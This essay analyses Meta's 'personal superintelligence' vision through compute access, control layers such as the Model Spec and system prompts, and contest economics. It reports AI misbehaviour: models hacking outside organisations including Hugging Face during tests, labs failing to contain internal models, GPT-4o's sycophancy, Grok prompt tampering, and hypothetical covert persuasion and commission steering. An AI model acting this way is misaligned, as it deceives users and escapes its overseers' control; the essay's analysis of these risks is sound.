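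This is the best argument for expecting wide access to powerful AI, and it doesn't depend on anyone's generosity, but it has limits. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply. In a shortage, the newest models could become more expensive while last year's abilities keep getting cheaper, and ordinary users would move to smaller models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents in the near future, or about one for every four people, if they all run on cheap models.

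### Why cheaper AI need not even out a contest

For many jobs, a more powerful assistant adds nothing once an existing one does the job well enough. If last year's model can find every illegal clause in a lease, a tenant who uses it is as well off as one who uses this year's. A home baker's bread also doesn't get worse when a neighbour has a better baking assistant.

A lawsuit is different because the other side is trying to win too. Suppose a tenant can spend $100 on AI and the landlord can spend $100,000. If the cost of AI falls fourfold each year for six years, the tenant's $100 will buy what $410,000 would have bought at the start, and the landlord's $100,000 will buy what would have cost $410 million. The tenant will be able to do things that only large law firms used to do, but the landlord will still have a thousand times as much computing power.

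Whether that still matters depends on how much useful work is left. The number of precedents about leaking roofs is limited, and if both sides have found all of them, the landlord's extra computing may be wasted. In finance, weapons or computer security, each side's progress gives the other something new to respond to, so the work may never run out. Genewein and colleagues forecast cheap AI but make an exception for such contests, because attackers and defenders might both increase their use as fast as prices fell.

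Something like this happened in mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who worked at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on problems related to Navier–Stokes, with extensive help from Claude and Codex. According to Willison, they made their breakthrough on 15 August 2026. On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems and set its own agents to work. By the time the two sides compared results, the pair had an important proof about a simpler set of equations, and OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

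They had assistants that were excellent by any ordinary standard, but OpenAI had a newer model, ten thousand copies of it and a reason to hurry. Willison compares the case to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for someone else's agents to find it.

The pair may also have helped to train their competitor. OpenAI writes that nobody looked at their work and that its proofs differ significantly from theirs. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products improved its models, but it "cannot rule out" the possibility. This uncertainty comes from shared hosting, because people who work through copies of a model that someone else runs can't easily tell what the model has learned.

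A delay of a few weeks can matter as much as a difference in budget. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A model can do that kind of damage without being the best in the world, as long as it finds a way in before users get the next update.

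### What Meta's auction would do

Zuckerberg writes that Meta's auction of extra computing power would guarantee everyone the lowest possible price, but he doesn't explain how the auction would work or how much computing the free version would include.

An auction has advantages over a fixed price because demand for chips rises and falls during the day. A student who needs a thesis checked by Friday could run the job at three in the morning, when few others are bidding, and pay almost nothing, while somebody who needs an answer within the minute would pay more. Under a fixed price, the student might find the service too expensive even while half the chips were idle.

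An auction works poorly when people bid for an advantage over each other, because it doesn't account for one buyer's hour of computing canceling out another's. If two companies in a $10 million patent case each believe that the side with more computing will win, each has reason to outbid the other, and both might pay Meta millions without changing the result. Their bids would also raise the price for the student, who has no part in the dispute.

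Meta could soften this by making the free share large, or by giving everyone an equal allowance to use or sell. The size of the free share matters more than the design of the auction, because it sets the minimum everyone can count on.

### Running a model at home

To have an assistant that no company can watch or switch off, a person can run an open-weight model such as Muse Glimmer at home. This is the only arrangement in which both the machine and the notes are personal.

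The owner has to settle for a less capable model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October. Those figures are for the largest open models, and 500 gigabytes of weights won't fit on a laptop. For models that run on a home graphics card, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found a lag of up to a year.

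A home machine also loses the efficiency of sharing. It has to move all of the model's weights for every token, as a data centre does, but for only one person, and it sits idle while its owner sleeps. It may run one copy of the model or a few, far fewer than ten thousand. It learns only from its owner, unless the owner chooses to send its experience elsewhere.

For many people this would be a worthwhile trade-off. A therapist who wants help with confidential notes may care more about where the notes go than about having the newest model. Users can also compromise by running an open-weight model on rented chips. They can then choose and alter the weights, but they depend on the data centre's owner and again compete with everyone else for computing power.

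### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is the opposite extreme, in which a developer uses a model that is unavailable to the public. OpenAI began training its Navier–Stokes model on 28 August 2026 and put it to work on 1 September, before training had finished. The company described it as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* confirms that the public had no access to it.

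Companies may never release some models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought it safe to release their strongest internal models. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

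Laboratories could therefore keep their most powerful models for themselves, as Zuckerberg warned. If companies use their best models only internally, people's personal assistants won't be the most capable systems, however good they become. But releasing the best models wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If a model's developers can't control it, their customers probably can't either, and giving a billion people assistants that ignore them would not give those people any power.

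Meta would also keep some computing power for internal use. Zuckerberg argues that any laboratory that refuses to let its AI spend substantial computing power on improving itself will fall behind. He therefore wants Meta and others to build enough data centres to support self-improvement while committing "the significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals. If Meta gave 70% to three billion users and kept 30% for self-improvement, the internal project would have more than a billion times as much computing power as the average user.

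## Control: who decides how everyone's assistant behaves

Computing power limits how much Ana's assistant can do for her, but it doesn't determine whose wishes the assistant follows. Before she types a request, at least one company has already given it instructions about how to treat her, and some of those instructions outrank hers.

### From training to the user's request

An assistant's behaviour depends on six layers of decisions, and its user holds only the last.

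| Layer | What it settles | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | What the model can do and how it tends to behave | The company that makes the model |
| Written behaviour rules | What it should refuse, and whose instructions come first | The company that makes the model |
| System prompts | How it behaves in a particular product | The model's maker and any company that builds a product on it |
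| Updates | When a new version replaces the old one | Whoever runs the model |
| Price and access | Who may use which model, and how much | Whoever runs the model |
| User instructions | What the assistant works on today | The user |

During training, a developer adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores can come from people's ratings, automatic tests or other models. The developer's written rules describe the behaviour this process should produce.

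A system prompt is text that software adds before a conversation begins. It does not change the model's weights, so a company can rewrite it in minutes. Suppose a travel agency's system prompt limits its assistant to recommending hotels that pay the agency commission. When Ben asks for a hotel, he sees an ordinary recommendation. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in the October 2025 version of its rules for models that users may not know about such prompts and may have different goals from the company that wrote them. If the assistant runs on an OpenAI model, the agency may not know what text OpenAI has added.

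Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* points out that a company giving away personal agents would also control the login system and the interface. If Ana lost her account, she could lose the notes that personalized her assistant.

### Where a user's authority ends

OpenAI published a major revision of the Model Spec, its rules for how its models behave, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries. Developers, the companies that build products on OpenAI's models, direct their products within those boundaries. Users direct the model's work within the limits that OpenAI and the developer set.

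The 2025 version set out this ranking in more detail. The blogger thezvi compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. The weakest rules are guidelines, which the model can drop if the context suggests that the user would want it to. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate doesn't have to give separate permission for swearing. User-level rules hold until a user or developer explicitly changes them. Developers' instructions outrank users'. Above those are system-level rules, which only OpenAI can supply and may vary with factors such as the user's age. At the top are root-level rules, mostly prohibitions, which no prompt or request can override. A web page or email that the assistant reads while working has no authority, so Ana's agent should ignore an advertisement's instruction to buy something.

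Users have a lot of freedom within these limits. If Ana wants to send an angry email, the model can mention that she may regret it, but it should not treat its guess about her future feelings as a decision she has made. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an agent with $4,000 and 24 hours to book a business trip to London. The agent must not exceed the budget or the deadline, even if it believes that doing so would serve the traveller better.

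OpenAI also had to decide what the model should do when a user's request contradicts their earlier instructions. For example, a user might tell the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, then ask for a chocolate lava cake. OpenAI decided that the model should ask whether they want to make an exception and place the order if they confirm. Thezvi would like users to be able to bind themselves more firmly, and he may be right, but for now OpenAI decides how binding such instructions can be.

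Some of the Spec's rules protect people other than the user. In one of Clubic's examples, the user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking, and the user asks for help with an invitation to his birthday party. The assistant can suggest ramen and minigolf but should not mention Leo's sobriety in the invitation. The revision also moved the rule about controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Thezvi regrets the change but reports that it may make no practical difference, because users already had similar latitude.

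Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgment than on rules. Claude should usually trust Anthropic most, then operators (the companies that build products on Claude), then users. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. Claude should always tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look for help elsewhere. A few prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons, apply no matter who is asking. Claude may refuse requests it finds seriously wrong, even from Anthropic, but it must not undermine the company's ability to correct it or shut it down.

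Under both sets of rules, then, a company can overrule a user. This allows an assistant to refuse to help a kidnapper, for example. But the public has little say in what the limits on users are. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it opposes concentrating control of AI in a few hands and wants more people to "help shape" it. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI invited comments on the new Spec. OpenAI can decide for itself whether to act on the comments it receives.

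### What Meta's definition leaves out

Zuckerberg rejects this approach. In his August essay, he says Meta defines alignment as ensuring that agents share "a person's goals and values, not our company's". He accuses most other laboratories of enforcing a centralised set of values, and gives the example of a model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. If that is what happened, he is right to complain, because the letter was lawful and ordinary, and the model put an opinion acquired in training above the user's judgment.

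His definition works less well when someone else has something to lose. Clubic describes a traveller who asks ChatGPT to get a $150 airline change fee waived by any means. Customer service says the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the traveller wants to pay.

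The lie would serve the traveller's goal, so the phrase "a person's goals and values" doesn't rule it out unless the traveller values honesty. Zuckerberg adds that there are "important legal and safety boundaries", but he doesn't explain what they are, so it's unclear whether they would forbid a small lie to an airline.

He would probably answer that the airline will have an agent too, which could demand a death certificate from everyone who claims to be bereaved. That would stop the lie, but people who really had lost a parent would have to find the certificate before changing a flight. Leo is in a worse position, because his agent takes no part in the conversation about his birthday. Only the user's assistant can keep his secret, and to do that it needs a rule that protects people other than its user. For a Meta agent, Meta would presumably write that rule.

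Zuckerberg also proposes widespread use as a test of whether Meta has solved alignment. He argues that people won't trust agents that work against them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But the passengers who have to find death certificates can't object to someone else's agent by refusing to use it. People also don't reliably reject assistants that are bad for them, as OpenAI found out in 2025.

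### Changes that reached everyone at once

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes to training, one of which rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

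The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it. The problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

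Users' clicks had helped train the model to flatter them, although no user had asked for a flattering assistant. Their approval was a poor guide to their interests, which is a problem for Zuckerberg's test.

The behaviour of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed suddenly several times in 2025. In February users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made early that morning. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers around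 the clock.

These measures did not prevent a worse failure in July, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to a change in the software around the model that had been live for 16 hours. The change had restored old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and had made Grok echo the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI removed the instructions and rewrote the software. Neither the failure nor the fix involved retraining the model.

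Neither company's users could have prevented this by writing better instructions. But central control made the repairs quick. OpenAI replaced the flattering model for everyone within days. If 500 million people had been running their own copies, many might still have had it months later, and some would have preferred to keep it.

### What a controller could gain

These failures embarrassed the companies and were easy to see. Someone who wanted to use everyone's assistant for their own ends would try to be less obvious, perhaps by slowly changing what users think.

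AI can certainly be persuasive. Experiments have found that a conversation with a chatbot can shift people's political opinions.

Hidden persuasion might achieve less. Suppose a company had its assistant covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy. The assistant could do this only when the subject came up, and it would have to be subtle enough that nobody noticed.

If the company ordered the assistant to campaign openly, the assistant might change more minds, but the campaign would be easy to notice. A slight slant could still add up, because a personal assistant might advise someone for decades.

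An agent can also affect what happens without changing anyone's mind. If Ana tells her agent to book a hotel, it can choose one without persuading her that it's the best. The company that runs the agent could make a great deal of money by moving one booking in fifty to hotels that pay it a commission, and Ana would have little chance of noticing from her own bookings. We can learn little from the persuasion experiments about this kind of influence, which grows as people hand over more decisions.

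OpenAI has rules against some of these abuses. In 2025 it promised not to allow its models to be used for large-scale manipulation. Under the new Spec, a user who has said she is a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision unless she explicitly asks for a partisan account. But OpenAI also holds the layers of control it could use to break these promises, and outsiders see only part of what it does.

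### Balance among users and over the system

Ben Goertzel distinguishes power among a system's users from power over the system itself, a distinction that applies to all of these layers. According to Shimabukuro, Goertzel expects the agents to depend on both Meta's machines and its licences, and notes that Zuckerberg writes almost nothing about how a superintelligence would get its values. Goertzel calls the result "the same old walled garden with a much bigger brain".

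Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, similarly argues in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026) that the owners of the infrastructure will still decide which models exist, how they behave, what they cost and how far people can personalise them. Personalisation can then create an "illusion of decentralization". He agrees with Zuckerberg that a single centralised superintelligence would be dangerous, but he doesn't think a society is democratic just because it has no single centre.

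Suppose Meta instructed all its agents not to help anyone organise a campaign against Meta. Ana, her landlord and her bank would be as evenly matched with one another as before, so Zuckerberg's balance of power would still exist among the users. But none of them could use their agents to campaign against Meta, so that balance would no longer restrain the company.

Brandtzaeg wants public institutions to provide that restraint. He points to New Mexico, where a jury found that Meta had deceived users about how safe its platforms were and had made it possible for young people to be sexually exploited there. Meta received a $375 million penalty, and just before Zuckerberg's essay appeared, a judge ordered it to pay another $567 million to help repair the harm. Users had been free to leave the platforms for years, but it took a court to impose these costs.

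Defenders of personal superintelligence can answer with encryption, open weights and competition, each of which would change a different part of the arrangement.

Zuckerberg compares Meta's promised private mode to the encryption on WhatsApp. That would be a big change, since Axios reports that Meta AI's current policies allow training on nearly every interaction, although the service recently added an incognito mode. Encryption would protect the user's instructions and deprive Meta of some training material, but the company would still control the rules, prompts, updates and prices. Encryption is also harder to provide for an agent than for a messaging service. WhatsApp's servers only have to pass messages along, while a server that runs an agent has to process their contents. And if Meta couldn't see the conversations, it would have more trouble noticing that an update had made its agents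 flatter people or help them commit fraud.

Open weights would move more of the layers of control to users. Someone who downloads a model can write its system prompt, refuse updates, run it without paying the maker for access and train it further to change its behaviour. Even Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that says it has worked to destroy Meta's business structure, accepts this argument, calling open-source AI "vital for defending against a future in which oligarchs control everything". The developer still controls the original training and decides whether to publish another model. Meta had paused its open releases before it published two models alongside the essay, and it could pause them again. Open weights also remove protections for third parties, because an owner who can train a model to drop a political opinion can usually train it to help with blackmail too.

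Competition between providers doesn't give users control of any of the layers, but it lets them choose who has that control. The person with the school letter could have tried another company's model. OpenAI relies on this argument when it gives developers broad freedom, because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose customers.

This works best for faults that users can recognise and dislike. They can compare prices or count refusals, but it is much harder to notice that an assistant favours certain hotels, and flattery may win customers. Switching is also harder if the new assistant doesn't know what the old one learned over several years. A rule that let people take their notes with them would help with that, but it wouldn't help Leo, who can't choose which assistant his friends use.

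### Whether developers have control

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that somebody controls the assistant, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, which describes the behaviour it is working towards. The new version of the Spec has a section on how the model should support human oversight, correction and shutdown, including by reporting evidence that something has gone wrong, though a model that had stopped following the Spec might not follow that section either.

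Platformer reports that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hacked outside people and organisations while developers were running routine tests of the models' cyber abilities. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in the incident with the secret message boards.

A model could also do damage by mistaking a real system for part of a test. Under a root-level rule in OpenAI's new Spec, it should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

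Platformer reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused internal work with its Astra model wherever security fell short of new requirements. The column criticizes Zuckerberg for treating safety as a question of who has power over AI when developers have not yet shown that they can control it. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that his essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company.

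In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg allows for a system that no person directs, writing that an AI that improves itself is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". He does not consider this inherently harmful as long as people collectively have more power than the system, and he wants laboratories to watch its objectives carefully. If that system designed the next personal agents, it would control the training layer, and Ana's instructions would come after decisions that neither she nor Meta had made.

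## Effects on others: when private help changes the situation for everyone

Suppose developers solve the problem of control, so that Ana's assistant does exactly what she wants and does it very well. She is one of a hundred applicants for a job as a museum archivist, and she asks the assistant to help her get it. It studies the museum's collection, improves her letter and rehearses the interview with her, and her chance rises from one in a hundred to perhaps one in five. Then the other 99 applicants get equally good assistants, and her chance goes back to one in a hundred.

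Ana briefly had a positional advantage, one that exists only while others lack it. She can't go back to writing her own letter, because against 99 polished applications she would do worse than before. The other applicants are in the same position. Economists call this an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing their own conduct alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, as this one would be if all hundred applicants preferred the days of plain letters.

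The museum now has to choose among a hundred excellent letters that reveal little about who wrote them. This is an externality, an effect on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. Externalities can also be good. If Ana's assistant fixes a security hole in her router, criminals can no longer use the router to attack Ben.

### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg argues that wide access makes society better, using lawsuits as an example. In Meta's August essay, he writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage even when they were in the wrong, but that if everyone had one, courts would deliver justice "much more fairly and efficiently" than they do today. A simple economic model of contests can test both claims.

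Ana and her landlord are in court over $100,000. Under a rule that the economist Gordon Tullock made standard, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If Ana spends x and the landlord spends y, she can expect to gain

100,000 · x/(x + y) − x

She should keep spending as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to the first term. She therefore stops when

100,000 · y/(x + y)² = 1

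The landlord faces the same calculation, so x equals y at equilibrium and the equation becomes 100,000/(4x) = 1. Each side spends $25,000 and still wins only half the time.

Ana and the landlord would have had the same even chance if each had spent $1,000. But if the landlord kept to $1,000, Ana could spend $9,000 and win nine times out of ten, so a promise to spend only $1,000 wouldn't last unless someone could enforce it.

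AI should make legal work much cheaper, but under Tullock's rule that doesn't reduce what each side spends. If a dollar buys each side a hundred times as much legal argument as before, their shares stay the same, so each still spends $25,000 and the judge has a hundred times as much to read.

Zuckerberg is right about fairness. Suppose only the landlord had a superintelligent lawyer that got ten times as much done per dollar as Ana's human lawyer. Each side would then spend about $8,300, and Ana would win one time in eleven. Giving her the same lawyer would make the lawsuit fairer by restoring her even chance, but it would also triple total spending, because extra spending does the most to raise a side's chance of winning when opponents are evenly matched.

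The waste grows as more people compete for the same prize. If N equally able parties compete for $100,000, each spends $100,000 · (N − 1)/N² and has a one-in-N chance of winning.

| Parties | Each spends | Total spending | Each party's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 | $10 |

A hundred contestants would together spend almost as much as the prize is worth, although each has an equal chance of winning it. The contestants would lose all the money they spent, but society wouldn't, because some of it would be profit for whoever sold the computing power.

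These figures depend on Tullock's rule. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that this rule belongs to one of two standard families of contest. In the other, success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio, and both sides may find it best to spend nothing. A more basic weakness of the example as a model of a court is that it ignores who is in the right.

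### When better lawyers make the court more accurate

Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, modelled lawsuits whose result depends on both who was at fault and how much effort each side makes. They found that the justice and cost of the system depend on how strongly effort affects the result relative to true fault.

A small change to Ana's case shows why. Suppose she is in the right, and superintelligent lawyers are so good at finding and explaining evidence that she wins nine times out of ten when both sides spend equally. Her odds of winning are now nine times the ratio of her spending to the landlord's. At equilibrium, her chance of winning is p = 0.9, and each side spends $100,000 · p · (1 − p), or $9,000. If the court were right 99 times out of 100, each would spend only $990. The landlord would spend less because more arguments would hardly help him,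 and he would have had less reason to break the lease.

In this version Zuckerberg's example works, because the result is both fairer and cheaper. But AI could also make spending more decisive. If the evidence were evenly balanced and doubling one side's spending nearly tripled its odds instead of doubling them, each side would spend $37,500.

Which of these happens probably depends on the dispute. If Ana and the landlord disagree about whether he returned her deposit, there is a right answer, and once both lawyers have found the bank transfer, they have little left to argue about. If they disagree about what counts as a "reasonable" rent increase, there may be no fact that settles the question, and each side can keep paying for better arguments.

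### Creating value and moving it

The same distinction applies outside the courtroom. Help can create value or only move it from one person to another. A useful test is to imagine that everyone gets the same help. If everyone had a better French tutor, everyone would speak better French, but giving everyone a better tutor for the entrance exam to a college with 300 places would not increase the number of people admitted.

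Many uses both produce something useful and help the user compete with others. An exam tutor can raise a student's rank while also teaching some mathematics. A bicycle maker's agent might design a lighter frame and also outbid a rival for advertising space.

Automation can create value and still harm people who had no say in it. Zuckerberg predicts that personal superintelligence will increase employment over time. In a reply quoted by Futurism, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if everyone gets a personal superintelligence, business owners "will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can". Their employees would have loyal assistants too, but that wouldn't give them a say in who keeps a job.

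Automation can even leave the business owners worse off. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models companies whose workers are also their customers. Suppose there are ten companies, and replacing one worker saves a company $30,000. The worker then spends less, which costs the ten companies $40,000 in sales between them. The company that lays her off loses only a tenth of that, $4,000, and comes out $26,000 ahead. If all ten companies do the same, each saves $30,000 but loses $40,000 in sales, ending up $10,000 worse off. A company that refused to join in would save nothing and still lose $36,000 in sales because of the other nine, so it would be worse off than if it had joined them.

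These round numbers are only an example. With the paper's own illustrative figures, limited automation raises the companies' joint profits but lowers workers' total income. With the same figures, companies in a very competitive market automate twice as much as would maximise joint profits. The result also depends on laid-off workers not finding equally well-paid jobs. If they found better-paid ones, as Zuckerberg hopes, their extra spending would benefit every company, and the model implies that companies would automate too little. The model also counts money rather than goods, so it can understate what people gain from cheaper products.

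In this model, competition makes the harm worse. A monopolist would take the lost sales into account because it would bear all of them, while one company among a hundred would bear only a hundredth. Adding competitors therefore gives each company less reason to hold back, whereas Zuckerberg expects people and businesses with competing interests to check one another.

### Training for a world that doesn't respond

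An assistant's actions can also stop benefiting its own user once other people and systems react to them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Although every system does its job, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

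Trivedi and colleagues trace such failures to how developers train and test AI. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes a state s, such as which tables are free, and takes an action a, such as booking one. A fixed rule, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′, and another gives the reward. Because neither rule depends on the system's strategy, there is a best strategy, and more training can bring the system closer to it.

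Once other people and systems adapt, a better model is a Markov game, in which the next state depends on everyone's actions and each participant has its own reward. Each participant's best strategy depends on what the others do, and there are often several equilibria, some much worse than others. Trivedi and colleagues use the term "endogenous non-stationarity" for changes in the environment that the system's own strategy provokes. An example is a restaurant that starts overbooking because of phantom bookings, as opposed to one that just gets busier in December.

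Suppose a developer tests phantom bookings on last year's records and finds that the share of users who get a table rises from 70% to 95%. Restaurants can't react in a test on old records, but after the release they overbook, rival assistants copy the trick, and the share falls to 60%. The paper calls the difference between performance on old data and performance after release, here 35 percentage points, the train-test-deploy gap. It calls optimisation self-undermining when changes that improve performance on old data worsen performance after release, which can happen because people have more reason to change their behaviour the more a system exploits it.

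The paper's mathematical argument for this assumes that others respond strongly and that their responses hurt the system. These assumptions are plausible for restaurant bookings but much less so for French lessons. The argument therefore identifies when the problem should arise, but not how common it will be.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence could predict how everyone would respond, because no historical data can describe a world in which that system is already operating on a large scale. People may also react to the prediction itself, as when an election forecast changes who turns out to vote. Even a correct prediction would give the people affected no chance to object. Developers could reduce the first two problems by testing systems against opponents that learn and respond, as Trivedi and colleagues recommend.

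Some people would prefer a single well-aligned system, since many competing ones can collude, deadlock or race to the bottom. Trivedi and colleagues accept that decentralisation guarantees nothing, but reply that even a single system would have to operate among people and institutions that adapt to it, and that if its alignment were slightly wrong, nothing else would catch the mistake. They also don't expect competition alone to produce cooperation. It tends to do so when the same identifiable partners deal with one another repeatedly and can punish cheating, but AI agents may be anonymous and easy to replace.

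Genewein and colleagues respond directly to the paper, and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind is an author of both works. Their measure of general intelligence covers every task that a computer could simulate, including tasks that involve cooperation and environments that change in response. In principle, then, a system with a very high score would have to take other agents into account. They concede in a footnote that developers mostly test systems on static tasks, and that building a highly cooperative superintelligence will probably take more careful training and evaluation than is usual today.

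Their answer is convincing about what a superintelligence could do, but it doesn't settle what would happen if many worked for different people. Two lawyers who understood each other perfectly would still spend $25,000 each under Tullock's rule, because each would pursue its own client's interests. To do better, they would need a binding deal.

### Whether assistants could bargain

Ana and her landlord can make such a deal by settling out of court. If they fight on under Tullock's rule, Ana can expect to end up with $25,000 after costs, and the landlord can expect to lose $75,000. Both would be better off if he paid her $50,000 before either hired a lawyer.

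The economist Ronald Coase applied the same reasoning to externalities. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) gives the usual version of his theorem, which is that rational agents will reach an optimal distribution of resources on their own if property rights are well-defined and there are no transaction costs. Transaction costs include the cost of finding the people affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement.

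Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal agents could make these costs very small. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the owner of a delivery truck wants to use a street where a child has asthma. Say the shortcut would save the owner $5. If the residents would together want at least $8 to put up with the fumes, the truck takes another route. If they would accept $3, the owner can pay them $4 and everyone gains. Today nobody would consult forty households over $5, but their agents could negotiate in a second. The residents' agents could also waive the fee for a neighbour in labour who needed to get to hospital.

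*The Coasean Singularity?* similarly predicts that agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines agents that "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify on our behalf". If this worked, many of the harms that assistants caused would have a price, which the assistants would take into account.

It would work only under certain conditions, several of which Krier discusses. Someone has to decide who starts with which rights. If the truck has a right to use the street, the residents must pay to keep it away, and those on a poor street may not be able to afford that. Krier would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. He would also give people vouchers for agents or computing power so that everyone could take part, and rely on courts to enforce the agreements. Contracts that agents write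 themselves are still largely untested; *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether they help self-interested agents cooperate.

Easier communication doesn't make people honest, either. If a builder needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, the last one to agree can demand a very high price. Krier suggests that the homeowners' agents privately submit the lowest price each would accept and combine them into one offer. But a loyal agent may have good reason to exaggerate its user's price. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their true valuation private, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade takes place without an outside subsidy. Mismatched negotiating rules can also prevent a deal. In an example from *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping &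 AI Governance* (2026), one agent offers a discount only after three refusals, while the other walks away after two.

The companies in the layoff example would struggle to agree to stop the layoffs even if negotiating were free. If six of the ten made a pact to maximise their joint profits, each layoff would cost the six $24,000 in sales and save $30,000, so they would still go ahead. A pact among all ten would stop the layoffs, but each member could gain $26,000 by secretly breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that companies can't see how much of a rival's work AI does. They favour a tax on automation instead. In this example, the tax would be $36,000 per job, the part of the lost sales that falls on the other nine companies. Agents that could inspect one another's payrolls might make a pact enforceable, but the companies would first have to give them access.

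Bargaining also assumes that people know what they want before they start. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) defines a "manipulation externality" as an unpriced change that one agent makes to another's preferences. If the trucking company's agent spent a month persuading the residents that diesel fumes were nothing to worry about, their price for letting the truck through might fall from $8 to $3. The company would then pay the fee and send the truck through, and the deal would look fair by the residents' new standards.

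Some harms are too large for any payment to compensate. Krier accepts that someone who intends to release a deadly pathogen will not negotiate with the people it would kill, and that governments must forbid and prevent such acts.

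## Measured effects of many people using capable AI at once

Millions of people already use AI systems weaker than superintelligence while they compete for the same jobs, publish in the same fields and buy from the same sellers. Researchers have measured some of the effects on these users and on the people around them.

### Job applications

Ana's assistant improved her chances at the museum only until the other applicants had one too. Something similar happened on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers from around the world bid for them. Each bid consists of a price and a short cover letter. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes the letter, but only for workers with certain paid memberships. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

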